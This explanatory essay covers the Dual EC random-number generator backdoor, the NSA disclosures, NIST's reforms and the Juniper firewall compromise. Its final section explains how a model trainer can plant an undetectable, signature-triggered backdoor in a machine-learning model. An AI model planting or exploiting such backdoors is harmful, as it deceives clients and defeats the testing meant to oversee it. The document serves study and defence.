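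Green had worried that Extended Random might exist only in a special government edition of BSAFE. That would have undermined the backdoor theory, since the NSA had little reason to spy on its own government. The printers were ordinary consumer products, which removed that objection and weakened Ptacek's argument that the proposals were for government use. They are weaker evidence about motive, because RSA may have sold Canon the same build it had prepared for federal customers. The clash over number 40 also does not show whether the printers used Dual EC to generate their random numbers.

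## What did the 2013 disclosures show, and how was the generator withdrawn?

On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported that the NSA had been deliberately weakening encryption standards. They drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and published a few pages. They did not publish the memos behind their most specific claim, which was about a standard NIST had adopted in 2006. NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013, but issued a final standard without it only in June 2015.

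### The budget pages

The *Guardian* had shared more than 50,000 documents with the other two outlets. Most were about GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, but thousands were from or about the NSA. ProPublica's version of the story, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, describes a highly classified NSA program called Bullrun for defeating encryption. The agency used fast computers, court orders, stolen keys and the cooperation of technology companies, and introduced weaknesses into standards.

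The story presents this as a second attempt to get what the NSA had failed to get openly. In the 1990s, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys it would hold, but gave up after a public outcry. If Dual EC's designer kept d, they could similarly read traffic that other eavesdroppers could not, but unlike with Clipper, users would not know about this access.

The widely quoted figure of $250 million a year comes from a budget request for the SIGINT Enabling Project (SIGINT means signals intelligence, or electronic eavesdropping). In *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), the NSA requested $254.9 million for fiscal year 2013, after receiving $275.4 million for 2012 and spending $298.6 million in 2011. About $215 million of the request was for contract services.

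The project worked with technology companies, openly or covertly, to make their products easier to spy on. One of its listed aims was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". Other aims involved telephone carriers, 4G networks, a satellite signal and an internet voice service. The $250 million covered all of this work, and the budget does not list separately what the NSA spent on weakening standards.

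Parts of the request fit Dual EC well. The NSA wrote that its changes made systems exploitable "with foreknowledge of the modification", while their security remained intact for "the consumer and other adversaries". A trapdoor that works only for the holder of d has this property. Dual EC also uses elliptic curves, which are a public-key technology. In *RSA warns developers not to use RSA products* (2013), Matthew Green calls Dual EC the odd one out in SP 800-90 because the other three generators didn't use that kind of mathematics.

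But the budget pages do not mention Dual EC, NIST or any particular standard, and they describe plans for 2013, seven years after NIST published SP 800-90. They are good evidence that the NSA had a policy of influencing standards, but they are not evidence that Dual EC came from it.

The *New York Times* also posted a briefing sheet for British analysts newly cleared for Bullrun. Its page, *Secret Documents Reveal N.S.A. Campaign Against Encryption*, says the sheet covers the NSA's capabilities against widely used internet encryption. *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and Greenwald, 2013), the *Guardian*'s version of the story, says these capabilities extended to HTTPS and internet phone calls. That doesn't point to Dual EC in particular, because the NSA had other ways to read such traffic. According to ProPublica's version, the agency kept a database of keys for specific commercial products, many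 of them probably stolen from companies' servers.

### The memos that readers could not see

The claim about the 2006 standard is based on other documents. ProPublica's article says that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007. It then states without qualification that the NSA wrote the standard and pushed it aggressively on ISO.

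The reporters' quotations from the memos concern only the NSA's push for the standard. The memos called the effort "a challenge in finesse" and recorded that the NSA eventually "became the sole editor". No quotation mentions a weakness, a secret number or the choice of constants. The memos may have been explicit on these points and the reporters careful about what they quoted, or the reporters may have inferred the sabotage from memos about committee politics. Readers cannot tell which without seeing the memos.

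The *Guardian* went further, reporting that a secret document had confirmed for the first time that the NSA was introducing weaknesses into standards. But it described the document as showing only that the agency "worked covertly" to get its own version of a NIST draft approved for worldwide use. An agency could do that even with a sound standard.

The first stories did not name the standard (Route Fifty, *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013), but their reference to the two Microsoft cryptographers made it easy to identify. On 10 September, Perlroth named Dual EC in the *New York Times* and quoted the memos at greater length (*Government Announces Steps to Restore Confidence on Encryption Standards*, 2013). She wrote that the memos "suggest" the NSA had generated the algorithm, but stated as fact that it contained a back door for the agency. She did not include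 any new quotation about a back door.

The longer quotations show that the NSA was behind the American substitute for ISO's 2003 draft. Perlroth reports that Canada's CSE was running ISO's process at the time. According to one memo, "behind-the-scenes finessing" with CSE and the head of the Canadian delegation prepared the way for the NSA "to submit a rewrite of the draft".

This account changes the meaning of two often-quoted phrases. Bernstein and colleagues had presumed that "a challenge in finesse" described the blunt American takeover, but in the memo it describes the start of the effort, which apparently meant winning over the Canadians. "Sole editor" refers to ISO's document, not NIST's. The substitute was a complete standard for random-number generation that included Dual EC, so the NSA's wish to control the text is weaker evidence about Dual EC than it would be if the agency had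 submitted the generator alone.

All three outlets withheld some details from the documents they published or described. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) explains that no document in Snowden's archive identified even most of the standards the NSA had targeted. There was a concern that naming one or two would make the public think the rest were safe. Some editors also seemed to worry about telling terrorists which standards to avoid. In January 2016, The Intercept restored one contested passage in the budget pages. It mentioned "the two leading encryption chips" without naming them.

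The US government did not dispute the reporting. The day after the stories appeared, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that they gave adversaries a road map and revealed "specific and classified details" about how the government broke encryption. That amounts to a general acknowledgement that the documents were real, but not to an admission about the 2006 standard, because the statement addressed the coverage as a whole.

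### The case for deliberate planting

There is little doubt that the NSA supplied the points. The dispute is about how it made them and whether it kept d.

The most telling evidence is an October 2004 email in which Don Johnson told NIST that the NSA had rejected a publicly derived Q and forbidden him to discuss the idea. Johnson was explaining the design to a colleague nine years before the scandal, and had no apparent reason to make the agency look bad. Unlike the memos, the email is public. A public derivation would also have protected the NSA from later suspicion with almost no extra work. But Johnson didn't give the agency's reason for rejecting it, and may not have known it.

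The memos are the only evidence that might directly show whether the NSA intended the weakness. Three newsrooms vouched for the stories, and nothing in the government's reply suggested that the documents were forged. But the claim that the NSA engineered the weakness appears only in the reporters' summary, and they qualified it. It is reasonable to give that summary some weight, but less than a published page of the memos with the same content.

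The alleged payment to RSA Security matters mainly because it undermines the claim by Richard George, the former NSA technical director, that the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use. That could explain paying for Dual EC as an option in the products the NSA bought, but not as the default, which also affected customers who had never asked for it.

George's account also conflicts with the trapdoor theory less than it seems to. If the NSA held d and kept it secret, it could safely use Dual EC in its own equipment, because nobody else could predict the output. The agency could therefore have wanted the generator both to protect its own devices and to spy on other people's. George might have known only about the first purpose, since his directorate protected government communications and a different part of the agency intercepted foreign ones. This is a guess, but it would explain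 how he could be sincere even if the NSA had chosen the points to create a backdoor.

The best innocent explanation is that designers at the NSA generated Q from a random number around the turn of the century, as one would generate any key, and then deleted the number or filed it away. In this account, the Department of Defense then built the points into its equipment. The agency refused to tell outsiders where Q had come from because it treated most things as secret, and it defended its points because replacing them would be expensive. This explains the classified origin, the slowness, the concern for existing devices and perhaps even the silencing of Johnson. It does not explain the RSA payment well, and it requires that the world's most experienced code-makers failed to notice a kind of trapdoor that Young and Yung had described in 1997.

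The closest the NSA came to an apology was a January 2015 letter by Michael Wertheimer, its director of research. He wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC "immediately after security researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor" and called its failure to do so "regrettable".

Wertheimer's concession mattered because the NSA had spent years defending the algorithm, but he expressed regret only for what the agency did after others had found the problem. In those sentences he did not say how the NSA had made Q, whether it had kept d, or why it had rejected a public procedure in 2004, before any researcher had announced a trapdoor. Even counting only from when others found the problem, the failure lasted years, because Niels Ferguson had warned the X9 group in 2005.

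Later writers often treat the matter as settled. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, a study of how NIST recovered from the affair, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) state that the NSA "had built a backdoor into commercial encryption products", but elsewhere they write that there was "strong reason to believe" the NSA knew the relationship between the points. The second wording fits the evidence better, because no public document shows the number d or describes anyone using it. A backdoor planted by the NSA is still by far the most likely explanation, since it accounts for the refusal, the payment and the reported memos together, while an innocent account needs a separate explanation for each.

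### Twenty-one months to a new standard

NIST responded to the stories within days. The formal process took much longer, as the main steps show.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2013 | NIST reopens SP 800-90A and two companion drafts for public comment |
| September 2013 | A NIST bulletin strongly recommends against using Dual EC |
| 19 September 2013 | RSA Security advises its customers to stop using it |
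| 18 December 2013 | A presidential review group reports on the NSA |
| 21 April 2014 | NIST issues a draft of the standard without Dual EC |
| 24 June 2015 | NIST publishes the final version, SP 800-90A Revision 1 |

In its statement of 10 September, which Perlroth quotes, NIST said it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". It also attributed the allegations to confusion about the roles of different organizations and noted that the law required it to consult the NSA. But few people had accused NIST of deliberately weakening the standard. The stories accused the NSA, which might have deceived NIST even if NIST acted in good faith. Green told Perlroth he knew from people at NIST that a number of them felt betrayed by their NSA colleagues.

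The bulletin went further than the statement by advising users to stop using the generator until NIST had resolved the security concerns and reissued the standard. NIST did not claim to know that anyone held d. It had kept Dual EC in November 2007, citing a lack of evidence that anyone did, and the mathematics had not changed since then. The bulletin showed that NIST could warn people away from an algorithm while still investigating it, and the same reasoning would have applied in 2007.

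RSA followed NIST's advice and told customers to stop using Dual EC in BSAFE and in another product, its Data Protection Manager. For many of them, the remedy was to switch to another approved generator. Green explains that the FIPS 140-2 rules typically required a product to process its random numbers through an approved generator, even if it had a decent hardware source of randomness.

In December, the presidential group gave more general advice, recommending that the government "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards". This recommendation is not a finding that the NSA had planted anything in Dual EC. Two days later, Reuters reported the RSA contract.

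When NIST issued its draft in April 2014, it urged users to move to one of the three remaining generators as quickly as possible. According to Project Bullrun, the comment period ended on 23 May and the final version appeared thirteen months later. In its press release, NIST said it was removing Dual_EC_DRBG because of "concerns that it might contain a weakness" that would let attackers predict the output. It did not say who might have put the weakness there. This wording made the removal easy to justify, because the possibility of a trapdoor was beyond dispute and NIST did not have to take a position on the NSA's conduct.

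### What the outside reviewers faulted

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology convened its panel of outside experts in spring 2014. NIST had dropped Dual EC from the draft by then, so the panel's question was how NIST had come to approve the generator.

Edward Felten criticized NIST's lack of expertise in elliptic curves, while Steven Lipner and Bart Preneel criticized its acceptance of the NSA's argument about existing devices. Lipner wanted security to come first among NIST's principles, followed by transparency about the process and the product. Preneel asked NIST to add "due process" and the avoidance of undue influence to its principles. He also asked it to define "consult", "coordination" and "work closely" as it used them to describe its dealings with the NSA.

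Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, made the most sweeping demand. He wrote that NIST should greatly reduce its reliance on the NSA's expertise, and that all their communications about standards should be in writing and on the public record. The committee accepted that NIST would keep consulting the NSA but, as Kostyuk and Landau report, wanted NIST to be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it.

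NIST had been poorly equipped to do that. Kostyuk and Landau count only four cryptographers on its staff when it approved Dual EC. They also point to a mistake in reasoning that Kelsey had identified in his 2014 slides. NIST had looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the generator, and found none, but had not considered whether someone could have, which Ferguson had already shown was possible.

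According to Kostyuk and Landau, the deeper problem was that NIST did not expect the NSA to act as an adversary, though NIST had reason to be wary. In the early 1990s, NIST had pressed for the digital signature method that industry preferred, but lost the argument to the NSA in the agencies' joint working group. In February 1994, NIST approved the encryption standard behind the Clipper chip, although 318 of the 320 public comments opposed it.

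The competition for AES, the cipher NIST adopted in 2001, improved NIST's relations with outside cryptographers. NIST invited designs from around the world, had them examined in public and chose a Belgian one. The NSA did not enter. The competition's success gave people a reason to trust NIST's procedures, but Dual EC never went through such a competition.

### New rules for an old partnership

In February 2014, NIST published NISTIR 7977, a draft account of how it develops cryptographic standards. NIST promised transparency, openness and balance, and said it worked closely with the NSA because of the agency's "vast expertise" and because the law required it. Many of the public comments on the draft were about that relationship.

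Landau, one of the commenters, asked what "works closely" meant. The phrase could mean that the NSA supplied algorithms, as it had for the digital signature standard, examined other people's, as it had for AES, or promoted its own, as it had with Dual EC. A group of civil-society organizations wanted NIST to explain publicly how much it consulted the NSA on each standard and which changes the NSA had requested. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, asked for a documented reason for every critical parameter and asked whether NIST trained its staff to recognize attempts at subversion.

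NIST issued the final document in 2016. Kostyuk and Landau single out two changes in procedure:

- **Written contributions.** NIST accepts submissions to a proposed standard only in writing, so that there is a record of who suggested each change.
- **Named designers.** If the NSA or another agency helps to develop a standard, NIST acknowledges it as the designer, even where it cannot name the individuals.

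The second rule would have made a difference in 2006. Readers of SP 800-90 would have learned that the NSA had designed Dual EC, and Shumow and Ferguson's audience would have known where the number under discussion came from. The first rule would have helped less, because Johnson's warning about Q was already in writing, in an email that NIST kept for almost ten years before it became public. Rivest had asked for a public record because outsiders can't use records they can't see. NIST still notes that both agencies normally review freedom-of-information requests about their joint work and may black out exempt material.

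Neither rule requires designers to explain how they chose their constants. The Center for Democracy and Technology's request came closest to addressing the defect in Dual EC, because designers documenting their reason for choosing Q would have had to either give a procedure that others could repeat or admit that there was none. NIST did commit more generally to giving affected parties "essential information" and to ensuring that no organization's contribution would compromise security. How effective those promises are depends on whether its staff can spot a compromised contribution.

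Kostyuk and Landau report that NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers by 2019. It also hosted five or six guest researchers a year, some of them funded by foreign governments. NIST therefore had more people who could question a design based on unfamiliar mathematics, including some with no loyalty to the United States.

The first large test was the search for encryption methods that a quantum computer could not break. NIST held a workshop in 2015 and later received 82 submissions from 25 countries. It avoided calling the project a competition because its new rules required a competition to have a single winner, and it wanted to be able to standardize several methods. Cryptographers still called it a competition, and NIST eventually used the word too, in quotation marks.

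Kostyuk and Landau take the turnout as a sign that NIST had largely regained researchers' trust. Their article also supports a less reassuring explanation, that cryptographers who wanted the world to use a new method had few other places to send it. They argue that no other organization could take NIST's place. Some participants still distrusted NIST. Daniel Bernstein had objected in 2014 that it was issuing standards too fast for proper examination, and he did not believe that it had closed its private channel to the NSA. Kostyuk and Landau describe him as largely an outlier in this distrust, but the new rules gave him no way to check whether the channel was closed.

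## What happened in Juniper's firewalls?

On 17 December 2015, about six months after NIST published its standard without Dual EC, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic sent over the internet between distant offices or users. The code let outsiders log in as administrators and, separately, decrypt VPN connections. Researchers found that whoever made the decryption possible had only replaced Juniper's Q with another point. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers had added everything else the attack needed in 2008.

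### What the patches revealed

Juniper gave few details, so researchers compared the firmware from before and after the repair. Juniper had also rebuilt its older releases without the unauthorized code. The security company Rapid7 (2015) found these the best to analyze because they contained few other changes.

The administrator access came from a fixed password. Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that there didn't seem to be any unauthorized code behind the decryption flaw. The intruders had changed Q and the stored answer to a self-test, in which the device runs the generator from a fixed seed and compares the result with that answer. A new Q produces a different result, so the device would have failed the test with the old answer.

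In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues describe how they reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS releases, an analysis they first published in 2016. Checkoway was also the first author of the TLS experiments. One of his nine coauthors on the Juniper paper, Eric Rescorla, had co-written the Extended Random proposal.

### The safeguard that never ran

In October 2013, after NIST had advised against Dual EC, Juniper published a page explaining why ScreenOS should be safe. Juniper said that ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" instead of the NSA's, and that it used Dual EC only to feed a second generator, ANSI X9.31, which supplied the random numbers for encryption. X9.31 is built on a cipher, so its output would hide the Dual EC output that an attacker needs to see. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates warnings about software flaws, listed ScreenOS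 among the products that contained Dual EC but did not enable it by default.

In the default configuration, X9.31 never ran. Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the code, which works like this:

1. The main routine sets a counter to 0 and calls a reseeding routine.
2. The reseeding routine gets 32 bytes from Dual EC and stores them in the output buffer, an area of memory. It copies 8 of them to X9.31 as a seed and the other 24 as a key.
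3. The reseeding routine uses the same counter to keep its place, and leaves it at 32.
4. Back in the main routine, a loop should now run X9.31 four times and overwrite the buffer, 8 bytes at a time. But the loop runs only while the counter is 31 or less, so it ends before it starts.
5. The program that asked for random numbers takes the 32 bytes in the buffer, which are raw Dual EC output.

In the previous version, ScreenOS 6.1, this could not happen because the main routine had its own counter. The shared buffer also made the mistake harder to notice. If the reseeding routine had used separate memory, nothing would have written to the output buffer, and the device would have returned the same 32 bytes every time, which somebody would probably have noticed. Instead, the buffer held new Dual EC output at each request, which looks random to anyone without d.

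Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this routine but could not find it until Willem Pinckaers pointed out the counter on Twitter. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for FIPS validation also missed it, and ScreenOS received its certificate with X9.31 as its generator.

Juniper's other safeguard, its own Q, protects users only if nobody knows the matching d. Juniper had used a different Q from the standard's since 2008, although Kelsey had believed that nobody ever used SP 800-90's permission to choose other points. That permission required the points to be verifiably random, but Juniper has never shown how it made its Q or produced evidence that it met this requirement. Green noted that Juniper could have settled the matter by hashing an English phrase to get the point. By October 2013 Juniper's statement was also inaccurate, because it had been shipping the intruders' Q for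 more than a year, apparently without knowing.

### One release, five changes

Juniper introduced Dual EC in ScreenOS 6.2, which it released in October 2008. The same release changed several other things.

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of X9.31's seed | randomness gathered by the device | Dual EC with Juniper's Q |
| Reseeding | every 10,000 requests | every request |
| Counter and output buffer | separate | shared with the reseeding routine |
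| Length of VPN nonces | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Generation of nonces | when needed | ahead of time, in a queue |

Checkoway and colleagues consider the first four changes essential to the attack. Dual EC supplied the trapdoor, and the shared counter and buffer exposed its output. ScreenOS now reseeded at every request, so it skipped X9.31 every time instead of once in 10,000 requests.

The longer nonce gave an eavesdropper enough of that output. With 20 bytes, she would have to guess the other 96 bits of the x-coordinate, which leaves about 2^95 candidates on the curve. With 32 bytes, she would have a full 30-byte block and two bytes of the next, the same amount Shumow and Ferguson used in their 2007 experiment. The VPN standards allow nonces of 8 to 256 bytes. An internet-wide survey found that most devices sent 20, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage in sending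 more.

The queues affected the order in which the device generated its numbers. ScreenOS agrees on VPN keys using the Internet Key Exchange (IKE) protocol, in which the two ends exchange nonces and Diffie–Hellman values. As with SChannel, a nonce exposes the private number from the same connection only if the device generated the nonce first. ScreenOS took both from queues it had filled earlier, and it always filled the nonce queue first. Without the queues, this exposure would seem impossible, because the code that assembles ScreenOS's reply handles the Diffie–Hellman value before the nonce.

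Suppose the device has just started and uses outputs 1 to 4 as nonces and outputs 5 and 6 as private numbers. The first connection uses output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its private number. An eavesdropper recovers the generator's state from output 1 and runs it forward to output 5. ScreenOS 6.1 had prepared private numbers in advance, but not nonces. Without the nonce queue, she could not have done this with a single connection. An eavesdropper close to the firewall could still have used a nonce from an earlier connection. The queue helped an eavesdropper near one user's end of the VPN who saw only that user's traffic.

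The five changes in one release that would help an attacker were not independent of one another, though the combination looks suspicious. Engineers who had rewritten the generator to return 32 bytes might have lengthened the nonce to use them all. Preparing values in advance makes connections faster, especially with a generator as slow as Dual EC. Reseeding a fast generator from a slow one at every request is harder to explain, because it loses the speed advantage. Green couldn't see what Dual EC added to the system other than a potential backdoor. The firmware shows only what changed, and Checkoway and colleagues say that learning why would require Juniper's internal records and its engineers' memories.

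### Decrypting a single connection

To test the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper SSG 550M, a VPN device that runs ScreenOS. They chose their own d, computed a Q from it, and put it into release 6.3.0r12, along with matching self-test answers and a new checksum. The device had no code-signing certificate installed, so the altered firmware did not need a valid signature.

The researchers set up three VPN gateways on the device, connected to each with the program strongSwan, and recorded the traffic. IKE has two phases, and the keys from the first protect the messages of the second. The researchers used the device's nonce to work out the first set of keys, decrypted the second phase, and used the result to compute the keys for the VPN traffic. They decrypted each of the three connections using only that connection's packets.

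How much an eavesdropper needs besides d depends on the version of IKE and on how the two ends prove their identity:

| Configuration | In the experiment | What else the eavesdropper needs |
|---|---|---|
| IKEv1, digital signatures | yes, with a 1024-bit RSA certificate | nothing |
| IKEv1, preshared key | yes | the preshared key |
| IKEv2, preshared key | yes | nothing |
| IKEv1, public-key encryption | no | the attack fails, because the nonces are encrypted |

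A preshared key is a secret that the administrator enters at both ends. IKEv1 mixes it into the session keys, so a strong one keeps the connection safe even from someone who can predict the generator's output. Many preshared keys are weak passwords, which an eavesdropper can guess offline by testing a list of likely passwords against the recorded traffic. IKEv2, the newer protocol, doesn't mix the preshared key into the session keys, so it lacks this protection.

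The single-connection attack also fails when the private number is older than the nonce. This can happen when the queues get out of sync, either because a burst of connections empties them or because the device uses several kinds of Diffie–Hellman exchange at once. The eavesdropper then needs an earlier nonce from another connection.

### Who chose Juniper's Q?

Juniper's first patches restored its original Q but kept both Dual EC and the loop that never ran, so anyone who knew d for that point could still decrypt the traffic. Checkoway's team presented its findings at Stanford on 7 January 2016. The next day, Juniper's chief information officer, Worrall (2016), maintained in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products* that the patched releases had fixed the decryption flaw. He also maintained that Dual EC with self-generated points was sufficient, "notwithstanding issues" with X9.31. He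 promised to replace both generators in the first half of the year but did not say how Juniper had made Q.

There is somewhat more evidence about why Juniper used Dual EC. In 2016 the company told a security researcher, Andy Isaacson, that it had been a "customer requirement", according to a message that Reuters described in October 2020. Juniper has not named the customer. Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified it as the Department of Defense, citing a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed. The sources said the department had made some future contracts depend on Dual EC, and that Juniper added it even though its engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. The article wrongly dates NIST's adoption of Dual EC to 2008, after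 the Microsoft researchers' warning. That mistake doesn't affect what the sources said about Juniper, but it is a reason for some caution.

Even if the Pentagon did insist on Dual EC, that doesn't explain why Juniper's Q differed from the published one. The NSA could have exploited its own published point if it held d, but it would have gained nothing from a point that Juniper really had generated itself. Either someone gave Juniper its Q, or the customer had a different reason for wanting Dual EC. *Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency* (Menn, 2016) reports that Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute considered the NSA the more logical suspect for the 2008 changes. He inferred this from who stood to benefit.

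In June 2020, members of Congress wrote to Juniper to ask how Dual EC had got into its products and who had changed the key, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*. In January 2021, Wyden and other members sent the NSA seven questions, which are listed in the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*. One was whether the agency had asked Juniper to include Dual EC, values of P and Q different from NIST's, or Extended Random. The members also requested a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that NSA officials had mentioned to Wyden's staff in 2018. According to Wyden's spokesman, the agency later said it could not find the report. In September 2021, Bloomberg quoted Wyden as saying that the NSA had refused to answer his questions.

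### Who replaced it?

The intruders' Q first appeared in releases from August and September 2012. Checkoway and colleagues say the password was added before a release they date to April 2013, while Menn and Bloomberg say it was added in 2014.

In its reply to the June letter, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed the intrusions on what it believed was "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". The attacker had got into a company network from which it could read and change the ScreenOS source code. Juniper did not name a country. Two unnamed people told Reuters that investigators had concluded China was responsible, but did not say what the evidence was.

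Bloomberg attributed the break-in to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. It relied on two unnamed people involved in Juniper's investigation and on an internal document that it had seen but did not publish. By this account, the hackers stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper noticed the theft but thought the hackers were trying to steal trade secrets. It did not notice that they soon came back, reached the server where the company prepared new releases, and changed Q.

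China's foreign ministry rejected such accusations as lacking conclusive evidence. In early 2021, CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible or what data they had accessed. One person familiar with the investigation told CyberScoop that the methods pointed to hackers sponsored by China. The three news outlets agree, but they may have spoken to some of the same people, and outsiders have not been able to examine the evidence. China is the best-supported answer, but the support comes almost entirely from anonymous sources.

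Nobody has shown publicly that the intruders read any traffic. According to CERT/CC, Juniper said it knew of no malicious use but also that there was no way to detect it, so the lack of known cases should not reassure customers much. For about three years, the intruders could have read the traffic of any device running an affected release, provided they could record it. One reader of Green's blog speculated that a benevolent insider had spotted the backdoor and replaced Q with a point that nobody could exploit. This is logically possible, since nobody can tell from the new Q whether anyone kept its d, but it fits badly with Juniper's account of an outside attack.

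### Changing the lock

The incident came during a dispute over "exceptional access", the idea that companies should build encrypted products so that the authorities can read the contents with a court's permission. The usual objection was that someone might steal the government's key. The NSA calls a weakness that only it can use NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Two days after Juniper's announcement, ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a post on a cryptography blog, pointed out that if the NSA was not the intruder, an American backdoor effort had helped someone else get in.

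Checkoway and colleagues argue that, whatever Juniper intended, Dual EC gave ScreenOS the structure of an exceptional-access system, in which anyone who knew d, the secret value corresponding to Q, could predict the generator's output. The intruders did not have to steal Juniper's d, or even know whether anyone had it. They replaced Q with a value whose d they knew, which also shut out anyone who had known the old one. In Green's comparison, the backdoor had already taken care of the plumbing and wiring, so attackers could "simply walk in and change the drapes". Users and testers could not notice the change, because the output looked just as random as before.

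Juniper told Congress that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Green replied in CyberScoop that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to break in. He added that they had apparently used their access to alter it and spy on customers. According to Reuters, Juniper told members of Congress that a foreign government had converted the NSA's mechanism, but its letter of 17 July 2020 contains no such admission.

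A more serious objection is that an intruder who can edit a product's source code doesn't need an existing backdoor. Someone did add a new one to ScreenOS, the administrator password. But researchers found that password within days of the announcement, and once it was public anyone could use it on an unpatched device. Logging in with it also left a small record, though a skilled intruder could delete it. Using the new Q left no record, and even after researchers published Q, it was useless to anyone without its d. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding such a mechanism to software that lacks one would usually take far more invasive changes, which somebody would be more likely to notice. The 2008 code is a partial counterexample, since one shared counter disabled a safeguard for seven years.

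Governments have continued to ask for access. In October 2020, Bloomberg reports, the US Justice Department and its British and Australian counterparts issued a joint statement calling for "reasonable, technically feasible solutions". The quoted passage does not address the risk that someone might replace the key. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange for some kind of warning in case an adversary discovers and manipulates it. These requirements are meant to limit the harm if a backdoor is rekeyed.

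Supporters of lawful access could also reply that secrecy made the swap easy, since few outsiders knew that ScreenOS used Dual EC. A system required by law could have a published access key, and auditors could check every release for it. They could then catch a substitution more easily, provided they examined the software customers received and the intruder could not interfere with the check. Checkoway and colleagues want anyone who proposes such a system to show first that nobody could subvert it as the intruders subverted ScreenOS.

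## Can a machine-learning model carry a backdoor that no test detects?

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as "cat" or "approve". Its behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers called weights. A training algorithm usually starts the weights at random values, runs the model on examples with known answers, and adjusts the weights until most of the model's answers are right. Reading the weights usually doesn't reveal why the model gives a particular answer. A backdoor is a mechanism that someone hides in a model to change its output when the input carries a trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the traditional kind, in which the trigger is a fixed pattern that a model learns easily, such as an altered patch of pixels in an image.

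Researchers had competed for years to plant such backdoors and to find them, with each side repeatedly overtaking the other. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in any model, a trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can detect by running the model. In certain simple models, the trainer can plant one that nobody with that much computing power can detect even with all the weights to read. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as most of cryptography does.

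### A loan model from an outside trainer

Training a good model takes expertise and a lot of computing, so many organizations pay someone else to do it. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount.

The bank can easily check the model's accuracy by keeping back some past applications, running the model on them, and counting the mistakes. But this only tests the kinds of application that turn up in practice. Snoogle could have built the model to respond to a combination of digits that almost never occurs by chance. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which details to change, perhaps only the last few digits of the amount, so that the model approves them.

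Snoogle's position resembles the NSA's in the standardization of Dual EC. Snoogle does technical work that its client can't do alone, and it may keep a secret that gives it power over the result.

### What counts as undetectable

Earlier researchers had used "undetectable" loosely, often for backdoors that got past the detectors of the day. Goldwasser and colleagues defined the term. They define a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains a model and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model's answer reverses.

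Now suppose a tester receives a model and has to say whether it came from honest training or from the backdooring algorithm. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester does noticeably better than guessing. If h is an honest model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and the tester A answers 1 for "backdoored", then every efficient A must satisfy

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

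"Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible amount eventually becomes smaller than 1 over any fixed power of n, even 1/n¹⁰⁰, as n grows.

The definition has two main versions, which differ in what the tester can see:

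- **Black-box undetectable.** The tester can choose inputs and see the model's outputs, but can't look inside the model.
- **White-box undetectable.** The tester receives a complete description of the model, including every weight.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability because a tester who has the weights can also run every black-box test.

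The definition compares a backdoored model with the models honest training would have produced, so a backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one. Otherwise, the bank could detect the backdoor by counting mistakes. The definition also implies that inputs with a trigger must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

By this standard, a backdoor in Dual EC's constant Q is undetectable in the strongest sense, because even unlimited computing power would not reveal whether the designer had made Q from a secret number. But Shumow and Ferguson could see from the published algorithm that a trapdoor was possible, while someone testing a machine-learning model may have no such warning.

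### A backdoor that opens to a signature

The backdoor that works for any model relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check that runs beside the original model. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the model's output with the answer the trainer wants; otherwise, the output is unchanged. Snoogle, the trainer, can therefore change the bank's decision on any application by writing a valid signature into the application's least significant digits.

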